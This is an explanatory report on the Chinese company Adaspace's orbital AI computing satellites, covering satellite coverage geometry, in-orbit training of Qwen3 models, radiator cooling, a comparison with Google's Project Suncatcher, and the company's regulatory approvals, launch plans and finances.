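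Zhao, a company representative, told Dahe.cn (2026) that when ground networks are unavailable, satellites could command humanoid robots, robot dogs, autonomous vehicles and drones "without blind spots". After an earthquake, for instance, a search robot might have power but no mobile signal. In *我国将加快太空算力产业生态培育*, Cui (2026) reports that Yu Guobin, a Chinese commercial space official, listed disaster relief, ocean observation, aviation, shipping and polar research as uses for a computing constellation.

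Even there, the model could run on the ground. In January 2026, the humanoid robot Embodied Tien Kung connected directly to an internet satellite from the Chinese company GalaxySpace and transmitted images from its cameras, according to Xinhua's *Beijing's 'Embodied Tien Kung' Humanoid Robot Connects to Satellite in Pioneering Trial* (2026). An internet satellite can relay such data to a data center on the ground, where larger models run on faster chips. Running the model on the satellite avoids the relay to the ground and still works if the ground station or data center fails.

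The robot could also run the model itself. A robot with an industrial Jetson AGX Orin, which on paper matches Adaspace's fourth-generation computer, could run an 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 without any radio link, though this would use some of its battery. Using a satellite would be worthwhile only if it offered a considerably better model than the robot can run alone.

The case for controlling robots from orbit is even weaker in a city. A signal through optical fiber can travel to a data center 100 kilometers away and back in about a millisecond, and the data center, unlike a satellite, never moves out of range. *Seizing strategic high ground of space computing power*, an analysis in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also argues that the core value of space computing is not replacing data centers on the ground.

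Robots and vehicles are not yet an established market for Adaspace. Its May 2026 HKEX listing document describes its customers as mainly technology companies, government agencies, research institutes, communications providers and universities. They buy satellites, or services for digital cities, urban administration, tourism and games.

### How often a satellite is in reach

Users in remote places also need a satellite overhead when they send a request. Deepak Sachdeva, whom the organizers of a September 2026 conference identified as the US Air Force's chief information officer, told China Daily that an answer that arrives the next day is useless. He expected orbital computing to be ready for demanding operations in 12 to 18 months (*AI heads to space as orbital computing gathers momentum*, 2026).

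Simple geometry gives the waiting times. A satellite close to the horizon is hard to reach because hills and buildings block the signal, so assume it must stand at least 10 degrees above it. The farthest point on the ground that can still use the satellite then lies at an angle θ from the point directly below it, measured at the center of the Earth:

θ = arccos(*R* cos ε ÷ (*R* + *h*)) − ε

Here *R* is the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometers, *h* the satellite's altitude and ε its lowest usable angle above the horizon. With *h* = 500 kilometers and ε = 10°, θ is about 14.1°, or 1,560 kilometers on the ground. The satellite moves through 360° in 95 minutes, so it crosses twice this angle in

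28.1 ÷ 360 × 95 = 7.4 minutes.

That is the longest possible pass. If Adaspace's twelve satellites are evenly spaced around their orbit, one follows another every 7.9 minutes, so even a place directly under their path loses contact for half a minute between satellites.

The long gaps occur because the Earth turns beneath an orbital plane that keeps almost the same direction, so any one place passes under it only twice a day. Assuming the orbit runs close to the poles, a robot at the latitude of Chengdu, about 31° north, stays within reach of the satellites' path for at most 2.2 hours each time, then waits about ten hours. Because passes near the edge of the path are shorter, the robot is in contact for roughly 3.2 hours a day, or 13% of the time. If the satellites fly in a cluster instead, they all pass within minutes of each other, and the total is far lower.

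Another Chinese service, a computing cloud led by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, had a similar figure, with service coverage of just over 10% when it opened for regular trials in August 2026, according to He Liang (2026) in *全球首个太空算力云实现常态化在轨试验服务*. The university's figure may refer to area rather than time, so the match could be a coincidence.

More satellites in the same plane would close the half-minute breaks but not the ten-hour ones. Adaspace's planned third group has fourteen satellites for an orbit at 525 kilometers, enough to close the short breaks if they are evenly spaced. Continuous service requires several planes, arranged so that every place always has one nearby. The table gives ideal minimums for near-polar orbits at 500 kilometers.

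| Lowest usable angle | Longest pass | Longest daily windows with one plane, at 31° north | Continuous worldwide service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (open horizon) | 11.6 minutes | two of 3.5 hours | about 60 satellites in 5 planes |
| 10° | 7.4 minutes | two of 2.2 hours | about 136 satellites in 8 planes |
| 25° (hills or buildings nearby) | 4.1 minutes | two of 1.2 hours, with breaks | about 420 satellites in 15 planes |

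Higher orbits reduce these numbers. At 1,000 kilometers, the top of the range Adaspace plans to use, about 60 satellites would be enough at 10 degrees. The planned 2,800 would be more than enough for coverage if the company distributed them well.

Satellites in dawn-dusk orbits pass over Chengdu only around sunrise and sunset, however many there are. To reach a robot there at noon or midnight, Adaspace also needs satellites in orbits that regularly take them through the Earth's shadow, where they depend on batteries. The company's plan includes other sun-synchronous orbits, which cross each latitude at a fixed local time, and orbits closer to the equator.

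Laser links offer another solution, because the satellite above the robot could pass the request to a computer elsewhere. SpaceX's *STARMIND* takes this approach, and its computing satellites send their results through the company's Starlink internet network. But a robot that can reach Starlink can also reach a data center on the ground, so orbital computing would have to compete on cost or capacity.

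A satellite's coverage area is also a poor guide to how many robots it can control. At a minimum elevation of 10 degrees above the horizon, one satellite at 500 kilometers covers an area almost as large as Australia. A computer that takes two seconds per decision and handles requests one at a time could make 1,800 decisions an hour, but a thousand robots that each needed one a minute would require 60,000. Processing many requests together would narrow the gap, as it does in data centers. Yang (2026) reports in *人工智能与太空算力双向奔赴* that several experts at the April conference still considered networking, heat, cost and the business model unsolved.

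### Who may command, and what happens when contact ends

Adaspace has not disclosed who may send commands through its system or how a satellite and a robot check the sender. Digital signatures would work for commands as they do for an uploaded model, but each command also needs a serial number and an expiry time so that nobody can record a valid "move forward" and replay it an hour later. Even an authorized user can ask for something dangerous, and a language model can misinterpret a harmless request, so the robot needs fixed limits on speed, force and location that no message from orbit can override.

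The company has not explained what its robots do when the link drops, either. The end of a pass is predictable to the second, so the control software can reject a task that would run past it. A sudden shutdown of the onboard computer, like those Huang and colleagues recorded, is harder to handle because a robot could be halfway through a task.

The safe response depends on the machine. A four-legged robot can usually stand still and wait for the next satellite. A drone cannot hover for ten hours, so it needs a stored route home or a place to land. A car that stops in its lane may cause an accident.

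## October and November 2026: the second group of satellites and training in orbit

Qwen-3 and the other language models that Adaspace had run in orbit had been trained on the ground. With its second group of satellites, the company set out to train a model in space, which takes far more memory, electricity and cooling than using one to answer questions.

A Zhuque-2E rocket lifted off from the Jiuquan area at 7:40 p.m. Beijing time on 14 October 2026. It carried ten satellites, eight of them Adaspace's, according to Xinhua's *China's Zhuque-2E rocket launches 10 satellites into space* (2026). The other two test laser communications for the company Lanta Intelligence. Yicai Global's *China's LandSpace Sends 10 New Satellites Into Space* (2026) gives the rocket's capacity as four tons to a sun-synchronous orbit at 500 kilometers. Adaspace designed its eight satellites for dawn-dusk orbits,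 which are sun-synchronous. At about that altitude, the ten satellites could average at most 400 kilograms each, though one may be much heavier than the rest.

The eight satellites carry high-performance computers, low-light cameras, and laser terminals that link them to one another and to the ground. Adaspace planned to test a liquid cooling system, large folding radiators, a laser network, and the training of foundation models. *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* (Deng, 2026) describes the eight as the first batch of the second group, so more should follow.

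The launch raised the project's total computing power from five POPS to about 50. Most of the computing power in the company's "largest constellation" in orbit comes from one satellite, Libra. It is rated at 32 PFLOPS at 8-bit floating-point precision (FP8), more than six times the rating of the whole first group. The other seven satellites in the second group provide about 13 POPS in total, or a little under two each, which is close to the rating of Adaspace's sixth-generation computer.

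### What CAICT confirmed

Adaspace, by then listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, announced CAICT's first test results for the group on 25 November, as 智通财经's *国星宇航(06935)公布星算计划02组AI智算星座的第三方在轨测试情况* (2026) reported. There were three:

- Libra has a nominal computing power of 32 PFLOPS at FP8, and Adaspace has verified training and inference services for Qwen3-32B on it.
- The liquid cooling loop and the radiator work normally and can cool a 10-kilowatt computer continuously.
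- Libra trained a model without a break for 45 minutes and 33 seconds within a single orbit, updating all its parameters.

Adaspace's English press release, *CAICT Tests Confirm Adaspace's In-Orbit Training World Record* (ACN Newswire, 2026), presents the third result as a world record. It attributes a more modest conclusion to CAICT, that the project's technical approach is "initially feasible" and the tests can supply engineering data for further work.

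At an altitude of 500 kilometers, 45 minutes is just under half an orbit and about four times as long as the longest possible pass over a ground station, so Libra must have been out of contact with any given station for most of the training. Training can continue through these gaps because the computer needs no new instructions once it has the data and the program.

The business news site Jiemian argues in *中国信通院发布国星宇航“星算”计划最新测试数据* (2026) that the tests help the industry distinguish theoretical computing power from power that is usable in orbit. But the 32 PFLOPS figure is theoretical too, and a measured speed, such as the number of tokens Libra processed per second during training, would have helped much more. Neither Jiemian nor Adaspace gives one or explains whether CAICT took its own measurements or checked data supplied by Adaspace.

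Eight NVIDIA H100 chips are rated at a total of 31.7 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second if the count assumes sparsity, which is almost the same as Libra's 32 PFLOPS. The match may be a coincidence, because Adaspace has not named its chips and the United States has restricted exports of the H100 to China since 2022. But Libra's rating could likewise be doubled to account for sparsity, in which case Libra would reach only 16 PFLOPS on an ordinary model.

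### What happens in a training step

Training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of text and estimates, at each position, how likely every possible token is to come next. The program then compares these estimates with the real text and calculates the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the correct tokens a low probability. For one token, the usual formula is

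loss = −ln(probability of the correct token).

A model that gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39 on that token. At 50%, the loss falls to 0.69.

Next comes backpropagation. Starting from the loss, the program works backward through the layers and calculates a gradient for every parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. In the weight update, it then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

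new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient.

A model with a single parameter *w* illustrates the cycle. Suppose it predicts *w* × 3, the correct answer is 9, *w* starts at 2, and the loss is the square of the error. The forward pass gives 6, so the loss is 9. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update raises *w* to 2.18. The next prediction is 6.54, and the loss drops to about 6.05. Training Qwen3-32B follows the same cycle with 32 billion parameters at once.

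Full-parameter training updates every parameter in the model. Engineers often use low-rank adaptation instead, which requires fewer computing resources because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters, perhaps 1% as many. According to Jiemian, AI tests in space had mostly been limited to inference and light adjustments of this kind, and the industry considered it difficult to continuously train all the parameters of a medium-sized or larger model.

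Adaspace reports that the loss fell steadily during Libra's run. This is good evidence that the whole cycle worked, since a fault in the gradients or the updates would normally make the loss stall or jump. It is weaker evidence that the model became more useful, because the loss also falls when a model memorizes a small set of texts. The usual check for memorization is to measure the loss on texts the model has not trained on. Adaspace has published neither such a test nor the loss values, and the training data are unknown.

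### Why training needs more memory

For inference, Qwen3-32B can be compressed to 4 bits per parameter, so that it fits in 16 gigabytes. Training needs more precision because each update is tiny. If a parameter can only take values a hundredth apart, an update of one ten-thousandth is lost to rounding.

The program also has to store more than the parameters. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for each parameter to smooth the updates, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. A standard setup calculates at 16 bits but keeps a more precise copy of the model at 32 bits, which requires the following memory.

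| Stored for every parameter | Bytes | Total for 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy, 16 bits | 2 | 64 GB |
| Gradient, 16 bits | 2 | 64 GB |
| Exact copy, 32 bits | 4 | 128 GB |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 128 GB |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 128 GB |
| All together | 16 | 512 GB |

This is 32 times the memory of the compressed model. It doesn't include the intermediate results of the forward pass, which backpropagation needs and which grow with the amount of text in each batch. The program can discard many of these results and recalculate them later, which adds roughly a third to the arithmetic. Engineers can also store the running averages with fewer bits, or move them to slower memory when the chip isn't using them.

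A satellite of the first group could hardly have done this. If its computer has 64 gigabytes of memory, as its similarity to NVIDIA's industrial Jetson module suggests, it could hold the 27 gigabytes needed to fully train Qwen3-1.7B. Fully training Qwen3-4B would fill the memory and leave no room for intermediate results.

Training is also more vulnerable to errors than inference. If a particle flips a bit during inference, reloading the model repairs the damage, but during training the error can enter the next update and affect all later ones. A careful operator therefore periodically saves the training state to permanent storage. For Qwen3-32B, the exact copy and the two averages total 384 gigabytes, which take more than six minutes to write at 1 gigabyte per second.

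### Which model trained for 45 minutes

Adaspace does not say which model it used in the 45-minute training run. Qwen3-32B is the only model the company names in its results, but the press release mentions it under the first result and describes the 45-minute run under the third, where it names no model. 智通财经 separates the two in the same way. In *Proyecto chino “Cómputo Estelar” completa pruebas de entrenamiento de modelos de IA*, Deng and Li (2026) write only that Libra trained "an artificial intelligence model" for 45 minutes.

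Jiemian comes closest to connecting Qwen3-32B with the training in orbit. Right after reporting that the model was verified, it concludes that Adaspace has completed the full cycle in orbit, from the first calculation to the updated parameters. It then gives the duration separately, again without naming a model.

The long run may have used Qwen3-32B. Both results come from the same satellite, and Adaspace counts Qwen3-32B among the largest models trained in orbit. But if the run had used that model, Adaspace would probably have said so when it claimed the world record. "Verification" of training could also mean only a few steps, or low-rank adaptation, which would need only about 70 gigabytes of memory plus the intermediate results.

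Libra probably trained Qwen3-32B in some form, at least briefly, but it is unclear whether it trained all the parameters for 45 minutes. Knowing the size of its memory would help settle this. Eight H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each would have 640 gigabytes, just enough for a modest batch of text and the 512 gigabytes that the standard method needs for Qwen3-32B. With half as much memory, the standard method would still work for Qwen3-14B, which needs 224 gigabytes, or Qwen3-8B, which needs 128.

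### How far 45 minutes of training goes

Suppose the model was Qwen3-32B after all. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and backpropagation about four, so one token costs

6 × 32 billion = 192 billion operations.

Chips never reach their full rated speed in training. If Libra ran at 30% of that speed, a reasonable assumption for well-tuned software, it would perform 9.6 quadrillion operations per second and process 50,000 tokens per second. Over the 2,733-second run, it would process about 137 million tokens, or roughly 100 million words of English, as many as in a thousand long books.

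The Qwen Team trained Qwen-3 on about 36 trillion tokens in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of a model's training. Libra would need about 263,000 such runs to process that many tokens. The table also includes less favorable interpretations of the 32 PFLOPS figure, all at 30% of the speed in the first column.

| Usable rating for training | Tokens in the 45-minute run | Time for 36 trillion tokens |
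|---|---|---|
| 32 PFLOPS, the full nominal figure | 137 million | 23 years |
| 16 PFLOPS, if the rating assumes sparsity | 68 million | 46 years |
| 8 PFLOPS, if the training also ran at 16 bits | 34 million | 91 years |

Even in the best case, pretraining would take several times the three to five years for which Adaspace designs its satellites. Spreading the work over many satellites would shorten it, but they would have to exchange gradients constantly. In the simplest arrangement, each satellite trains a complete copy of the model on different text, and the satellites average their gradients after every step. For Qwen3-32B at 16 bits, each satellite would produce 64 gigabytes of gradients per step. Sending them once over a laser link at 100 gigabits per second, the top speed in the first group, would take about five seconds. Methods that average less often would let the satellites spend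 more of their time computing.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B could process far more text in the same run, about 2.6 billion tokens at the full nominal rating. That is still less than a ten-thousandth of 36 trillion tokens.

Fine-tuning, which an operator might use to adapt an existing model to a new camera or to a particular satellite's fault messages, needs no more than 137 million tokens. At four bytes per token, that text takes up about 550 megabytes and can be sent in one eight-minute pass at 10 megabits per second. The trained model is much larger. Qwen3-32B takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and sending it to the ground at 100 megabits per second would take 85 minutes, or eleven passes. Fine-tuning in orbit is therefore easier to justify if the satellite will use the model itself or if the operator has a fast laser link to the ground.

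### Getting rid of ten kilowatts

For later satellites, the cooling may matter more than the training. The onboard computers on the two satellites that Huang and colleagues tested averaged at most about two minutes before shutting down, while Libra ran more than twenty times as long.

Adaspace's earlier satellites store heat in a material that melts. A computer drawing 10 kilowatts for 2,733 seconds releases about 27 megajoules of heat. Absorbing it would take about 137 kilograms of paraffin, a third of the mass of a 400-kilogram satellite. A computer this powerful therefore has to shed heat as fast as it produces it.

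In a liquid cooling loop, a pump pushes fluid through channels in metal plates that sit against the chips. The fluid carries the chips' heat to a radiator and then returns. If it holds as much heat as water and warms by 10 degrees Celsius as it passes the chips, the pump has to move about 14 liters a minute to carry 10 kilowatts. Data centers commonly use such loops, but a worn pump or a leak can't be repaired in orbit.

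The radiator then sheds the heat as infrared radiation. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power *P* that a surface radiates:

*P* = *ε* × *σ* × *A* × *T*⁴

Here *A* is the area in square meters and *T* the temperature in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. The constant *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter and kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity *ε* compares the surface with a perfect radiator, and good coatings reach about 0.9. At 300 kelvins, or 27°C, each square meter radiates

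0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ = 413 watts,

so shedding 10 kilowatts takes 10,000 ÷ 413, or about 24 square meters. A flat wing radiates from both faces, and one of 12 square meters, say two meters by six, would be enough in the ideal case. No such panel fits on a rocket with nine other satellites unless it folds.

Because the temperature enters to the fourth power, a warmer radiator can be much smaller.

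| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square meter | Surface for 10 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| 280 K (7°C) | 314 W | 32 m² |
| 300 K (27°C) | 413 W | 24 m² |
| 320 K (47°C) | 535 W | 19 m² |
| 340 K (67°C) | 682 W | 15 m² |

The chips' maximum temperature limits how hot the radiator can run, because heat flows outward only if the chips are warmer than the fluid and the fluid is warmer than the radiator. A radiator at 67°C leaves little margin before the chips overheat.

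The table also omits the heat that the radiator absorbs. The Earth gives off about 240 watts per square meter as infrared radiation. At 500 kilometers, an upright wing with its edge toward the ground absorbs roughly 58 watts per square meter of this, which raises the radiator area needed at 300 kelvins from 24 to 28 square meters. A surface that reflects 85% of sunlight still absorbs about 200 watts per square meter when it faces the sun, half of what it radiates. A dawn-dusk orbit reduces this heating and also helps with the power supply, because the sun is always on the same side of the satellite, so the solar panels can face it while the radiator stays edge-on.

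These figures can be checked against Chenguang-1, another Chinese satellite, which is a test for a planned orbital data center. It weighs about 400 kilograms and has a peak power of 6 kilowatts. Zhang Lu (2026), in *北京太空数据中心建设取得重大阶段性进展*, reports that its flexible graphene radiator sheds 500 watts per square meter. By the formula, a single face radiates this much at about 42°C, a plausible temperature for a cooling system. At that rate, a radiator would need 20 square meters to shed 10 kilowatts.

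Adaspace calls its radiator "ultra-large" but has not published its area or temperature. The claim that the system can cool a 10-kilowatt computer continuously also omits how much power Libra's computer drew during the 45 minutes. If it drew 10 kilowatts, the radiator must have carried most of the heat away, because a 400-kilogram satellite that held on to all its heat and warmed as aluminum does would have become about 76 degrees hotter in that time. At 2 kilowatts, the rise would have been only 15 degrees, and the satellite could have absorbed most of the heat itself. A graph in which the temperature levels off while the computer runs at full power would settle whether the system can cool it continuously.

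### The comparison with Google

Adaspace compares its record with that of a Google prototype, whose longest single run Adaspace says lasted around 15 minutes. The prototype is part of Project Suncatcher, in which Google is exploring solar-powered satellites that carry its own AI chips and exchange data by laser (Beals, 2025, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*). Google normally uses these chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), in its data centers.

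Google built the satellite with Planet, a company that photographs the Earth from orbit. According to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026), it is about the size of a refrigerator, carries four TPUs and launched from California on a SpaceX Falcon 9 on 1 October 2026. Four weeks later, Google announced what *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) calls the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit.

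The 15-minute limit predates that response. On the day of the launch, NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reported that the chips would run Google's Gemma model to answer simple questions, but only for 15 minutes at a time because of heat. The limit was part of the mission plan, and nobody had yet measured it in orbit.

智通财经 reports that Adaspace's satellite exceeded the continuous training time of Google's, but Google is not known to have trained anything on its satellite. NPR describes a model that answers questions, and Google's announcement also concerns an answer, so both refer to inference. Libra's 45 minutes of training may be even more impressive than the comparison suggests, because training keeps the chips' arithmetic units much busier than writing a single answer does.

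According to published figures, Adaspace's computer can run longer than Google's before it has to cool down, and their designs explain much of the difference. Google's satellite moves heat to its radiator through heat pipes, according to 快科技's *4枚TPU芯片上天！谷歌太空AI首秀* (2026). Heat pipes are sealed tubes in which a liquid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end, without a pump. The satellite then pauses to shed the stored heat. This is enough for Google's purpose of learning how its chips withstand launch, radiation and extreme temperatures, whereas Adaspace built its satellites partly to test continuous cooling.

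Starcloud-1, which trained the small model nanoGPT in December 2025, is a more suitable comparison for training, and so is Chenguang-1. Chenguang-1 launched on 24 July 2026, almost three months before Libra, with a compact model for monitoring the satellite's health that its developers intended to keep training in orbit, as 李 (2026) reported in *在轨验证“智驾”技术！中科天塔AI大模型随算力试验卫星出征太空*. Zhang Lu writes that by late November it had completed several inference and training tasks for outside users. Adaspace's press release mentions neither satellite. Without the length of their training runs, its claim to a world record rests on a comparison with a satellite that was answering questions.

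## The plan for 2,800 satellites against its approvals, launches and finances

When Wang Yabo announced the Qwen-3 run in January 2026, he also presented Adaspace's plan for 2,800 computing satellites by 2035. According to Xinhua, 2,400 are for inference and 400 for training, and about 1,000 should be in orbit by 2030. The finished network would provide 100,000 PFLOPS for inference and 1 million for training. Zheng reported that Adaspace expects it to serve hundreds of millions of machines.

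By early December 2026, the project had 20 satellites in orbit. Their combined computing power is rated at about 50 POPS, roughly 1/22,000 of the planned total if the units used for the two figures are comparable.

Adaspace has been more cautious with investors. China in Space quotes the figure of 2,800 satellites from an earlier listing document. In May 2026, the company instead described a network that could grow without a fixed final size, and set a nearer-term target of 100 satellites by 2028.

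### What each satellite would have to do

Dividing the planned capacity by the number of satellites shows how different the two types would be. The last row assumes Libra's ratio of power to computing, which is 10 kilowatts for 32 PFLOPS.

| | Inference satellites | Training satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,400 | 400 |
| Planned total | 100,000 PFLOPS | 1,000,000 PFLOPS |
| Average per satellite | about 42 PFLOPS | 2,500 PFLOPS |
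| Compared with Libra | 1.3 times | 78 times |
| Power for the computer | 13 kW | 780 kW |

An inference satellite would be only slightly more powerful than Libra, so the main difficulty is building and launching 2,400 of them. A training satellite would need 780 kilowatts. Solar cells that convert 30% of sunlight into electricity produce about 400 watts per square meter, so it would need some 1,900 square meters of panels, about a quarter of a soccer field. At 150 watts per kilogram, a good value for current technology, the panels alone would weigh more than five tons. Adaspace's existing factories handle satellites of up to 500 kilograms.

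The 780-kilowatt estimate may be too high, because Libra's computer may draw less than 10 kilowatts. If it draws 5.6 kilowatts, as eight H100 chips do, the same calculation gives about 440 kilowatts. Adaspace doesn't state the numerical precision behind its targets. If it counts 4-bit operations, which many new chips perform twice as fast as 8-bit ones, the power requirement would halve.

Better chips will help too, but computing per watt would have to double about every 17 months until 2035 for a training satellite to run on Libra's 10 kilowatts.

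### Launches and replacements

Adaspace designs its satellites to last three to five years, so it would have to keep replacing them. If each lasts five years, every satellite working at the end of 2035 must have been launched after 2030. The table shows the average number of launches per year this requires, counting only years when a satellite could be launched and still be working on the target date.

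| Target, at the end of the year | Without replacements | Five-year lifetime | Three-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 satellites in 2028 | 40 | 40 | 46 |
| 1,000 satellites in 2030 | 245 | 248 | 333 |
| 2,800 satellites in 2035 | 309 | 560 | 933 |

The 2028 target is within the company's production plan. According to 凤凰网科技's *国星宇航启动港股招股* (2026), Adaspace plans to build 16 satellites in the rest of 2026, 36 in 2027 and 60 in 2028. That is still a steep increase for a company that has launched 29 AI satellites in eight years.

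The later targets would strain China's launch capacity. The country put 377 spacecraft into orbit in 2025, using 92 rockets. Launching 560 satellites a year would take 70 rockets at eight satellites each, as in October 2026, and 28 even at 20 each. Adaspace also has to compete for rockets with two Chinese internet constellations, GW and Qianfan, which plan more than 28,000 satellites between them and had 244 in orbit at the end of 2025.

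Adaspace is behind schedule on its second and third groups of satellites. Wang expected both to launch in 2026, but by early December only the first eight satellites of the second group were known to have launched.

Some of Adaspace's satellites have also had short lives. The company had successfully launched 27 satellites of all types by May 2026 but listed only 15 as still in orbit. The unlisted satellites include XSD-15, which was used for the 2024 model tests and apparently lasted less than two years.

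According to 信報's *新股IPO丨國星宇航通過上市聆訊*, Adaspace has developed 26 computing satellites. If none has failed since May, 23 of them should be in orbit, including the 20 in the Star-Compute Project and three older ones. The other three are probably XSD-15 and two satellites that never reached orbit.

Adaspace lost those two in January 2026, the month of Wang's announcement, when a new type of rocket failed on its first flight. Both were experimental. Together they had cost about RMB 8.4 million, and the launch had cost about RMB 0.2 million. Insurers don't usually cover a rocket's first flight, and Adaspace expected no compensation from the launch company. Adaspace had also lost two AI payloads, worth RMB 1.8 million, because of another rocket problem in February 2021.

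These losses were small, but losing a whole group would be far more serious. Star Market Daily's *百亿商业航天独角兽国星宇航通过港股聆讯* (2026) reports that on 20 October Adaspace had orders for 114 satellites worth RMB 3.475 billion, an average of RMB 30.5 million each. Eight satellites at that price are worth more than the company's revenue in the first half of 2026.

### What the approvals allow

Adaspace says it has approval from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for 3,156 satellites, more than the 2,800 it plans. The ITU is the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies and the orbits that go with them. A government submits a filing on a company's behalf, and the ITU checks it against international rules but does not license the company, as SatNews (2026) explains.

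A successful filing enters the satellites' radio frequencies in the ITU's Master Register, which gives them international recognition and protection, according to *ITU Regulatory procedures for small satellite filings* (Loo, 2018). Other operators must take these frequencies into account when planning their own systems. The satellites' operator still needs funding, launches and any national permits required to build or operate them.

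The protection also depends on launching the satellites, because the ITU wants to stop countries from reserving frequencies they never use. The regulators approved one plan for 600 satellites on condition that the first 300 were in orbit by mid-2026 and the rest two years later (de Selding, *ITU approves Rivada Space Networks’ broadband constellation*).

In many frequency bands, an operator has seven years from the filing to begin using the frequencies. After those seven years, it has two more years to have 10% of its satellites in orbit, five to have half and seven to have all of them. If it falls short, the ITU reduces the number of satellites in the register. For 3,156 satellites, the first two milestones would be 316 and 1,578. Adaspace's deadlines are unknown because it has not published its filing dates or said whether these rules apply to its frequencies.

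National approval is a tighter limit for now. A company in China needs permission from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, before it produces a satellite. In February 2025 the NDRC approved 60 satellites for Adaspace, giving it two years to start production and then 30 months to finish. Since the company launched twelve satellites that May, the 30 months should end in the second half of 2027.

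If all 20 Star-Compute satellites in orbit count toward the 60, Adaspace may build 40 more under this approval. Beyond the 60, it would need permission for 40 satellites to reach its 2028 target and for 2,740 to complete the plan. The 114 satellites on order are already more than the approval still allows.

Adaspace produced five satellites before December 2023 without the required permission, and disclosed this to the NDRC when it applied for the 60. It reported no significant penalty and said the maximum fine was RMB 0.3 million.

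Each satellite also needs a frequency permit and a radio station license from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology before launch. These approvals cover the satellite and its radio. Adaspace cites no rule that required permission to upload Qwen-3 or that would require it to report replacing the model.

Rules on maps and images have affected Adaspace's business more. China bans foreign investment in detailed 3D mapping, so the company gave up that work to prepare for its Hong Kong listing. In February 2026 it also surrendered its surveying certificate. It can no longer collect satellite images or receive and decode them on the ground, and it lost its rights to data from eleven customer-owned satellites, including ten in the first group. It now buys images from others and expects to pay less than RMB 5 million a year.

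### Revenue from satellites and from computing

Adaspace's revenue rose to RMB 702.7 million in 2025, but its losses also grew. The table combines the company's annual accounts with figures for the first half of 2026 from 凤凰网科技.

| RMB million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 507.5 | 553.5 | 702.7 | 226 |
| Satellites and related services | 3.2 | 91.0 | 256.7 | 131 |
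| AI computing satellites (included above) | 0 | 77.7 | 224.8 | 125 |
| Satellite-based solutions | 460.3 | 440.9 | 443.8 | about 94 |
| Net loss | 139.3 | 177.2 | 255.9 | 151 |
| Share of revenue from the five largest customers | 56.1% | 77.5% | 78.0% | 91.1% |

"Satellite-based solutions" are mainly software and 3D models that Adaspace makes from satellite data for cities, tourism and games. They brought in most of Adaspace's revenue until 2025. In the first half of 2026, satellites brought in more than these solutions for the first time, although total revenue was 6.3% lower than a year earlier.

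None of these categories shows what Adaspace earns from computing in orbit. The revenue from AI computing satellites comes from selling the satellites, and the buyer pays whether or not anyone uses the onboard computer. Adaspace lists "space intelligence and computing services" among its solutions but gives no separate figure for them. Its example of these services is a system that generates 3D scenes for digital entertainment, work that a computer on the ground can do.

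According to 凤凰网科技, processing data in orbit already earns money, renting computing power to other satellites has barely started as a business, and data centers in space are a distant prospect. It gives no amounts for any of the three. Adaspace hopes to charge for computing by use or by the month, as a cloud company does, but it is unclear how many satellite owners would pay. The site says the company is currently like a building contractor that pays for the work first and collects the money later.

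Customers take an average of 611 days to pay Adaspace, and state-owned companies or projects they lead account for 73% of the unpaid bills. In 2025 the company wrote off or set aside RMB 95 million, mostly for old debts. Another RMB 93 million of that year's loss came from paying staff and others in shares, which uses no cash. Its operations brought in slightly more cash than they used in 2025, after an outflow of RMB 212.5 million in 2024.

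The company also depends on finding new buyers. One customer provided 35.9% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and the retention rate among satellite customers was 7.1%. Irregular sales are normal for a company that sells a few expensive satellites at a time, but they make it harder to finance a network that needs hundreds of replacement satellites every year.

Profit margins on satellites have varied just as much. The gross margin on computing satellites (the share of revenue left after direct costs) was 7.6% in 2025, partly because one contract for the new flat design brought in less than the work cost. The gross margin for all satellites and related services rose from 13.7% in 2025 to 53.3% in the first half of 2026, according to Star Market Daily. Half a year is too short to tell whether the higher margin will last.

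The 114 orders could let Adaspace build part of the network with customers' money, as it did with the first group. If enough of the orders belong to the Star-Compute Project, they could take it past 100 satellites. However, Adaspace signed 77 of them within about five months in 2026, and launch usually takes up to two years from the contract. Adaspace would also need customers' permission to sell computing time on their satellites.

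At the average order price, 2,800 satellites would cost about RMB 85 billion, roughly 120 times the company's revenue in 2025. Each year, replacing 560 of them would cost another RMB 17 billion. Mass production should lower the price, but the large training satellites would raise it.

### The Hong Kong listing

Adaspace's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 13 November 2026, after three applications in less than two years. The company sold 30.12 million shares at HK$24.90, the bottom of its price range, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI satellite maker Adaspace slips in Hong Kong debut* (2026). Demand was moderate, with investors applying for 3.43 times the shares set aside for the Hong Kong public and 1.79 times those in the international offering. The shares fell 1.2% on the first day, while the Hong Kong market fell 0.5%.

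The listing raised HK$750 million, or HK$652 million after costs, according to Adaspace's allotment announcement. The company sold only 5% of its shares, at a price that valued it at about HK$15 billion. Ye Guofu, an existing shareholder and the founder of the retail chain Miniso, bought almost a quarter of the shares on offer. The private funding round of April 2026 had raised several times as much.

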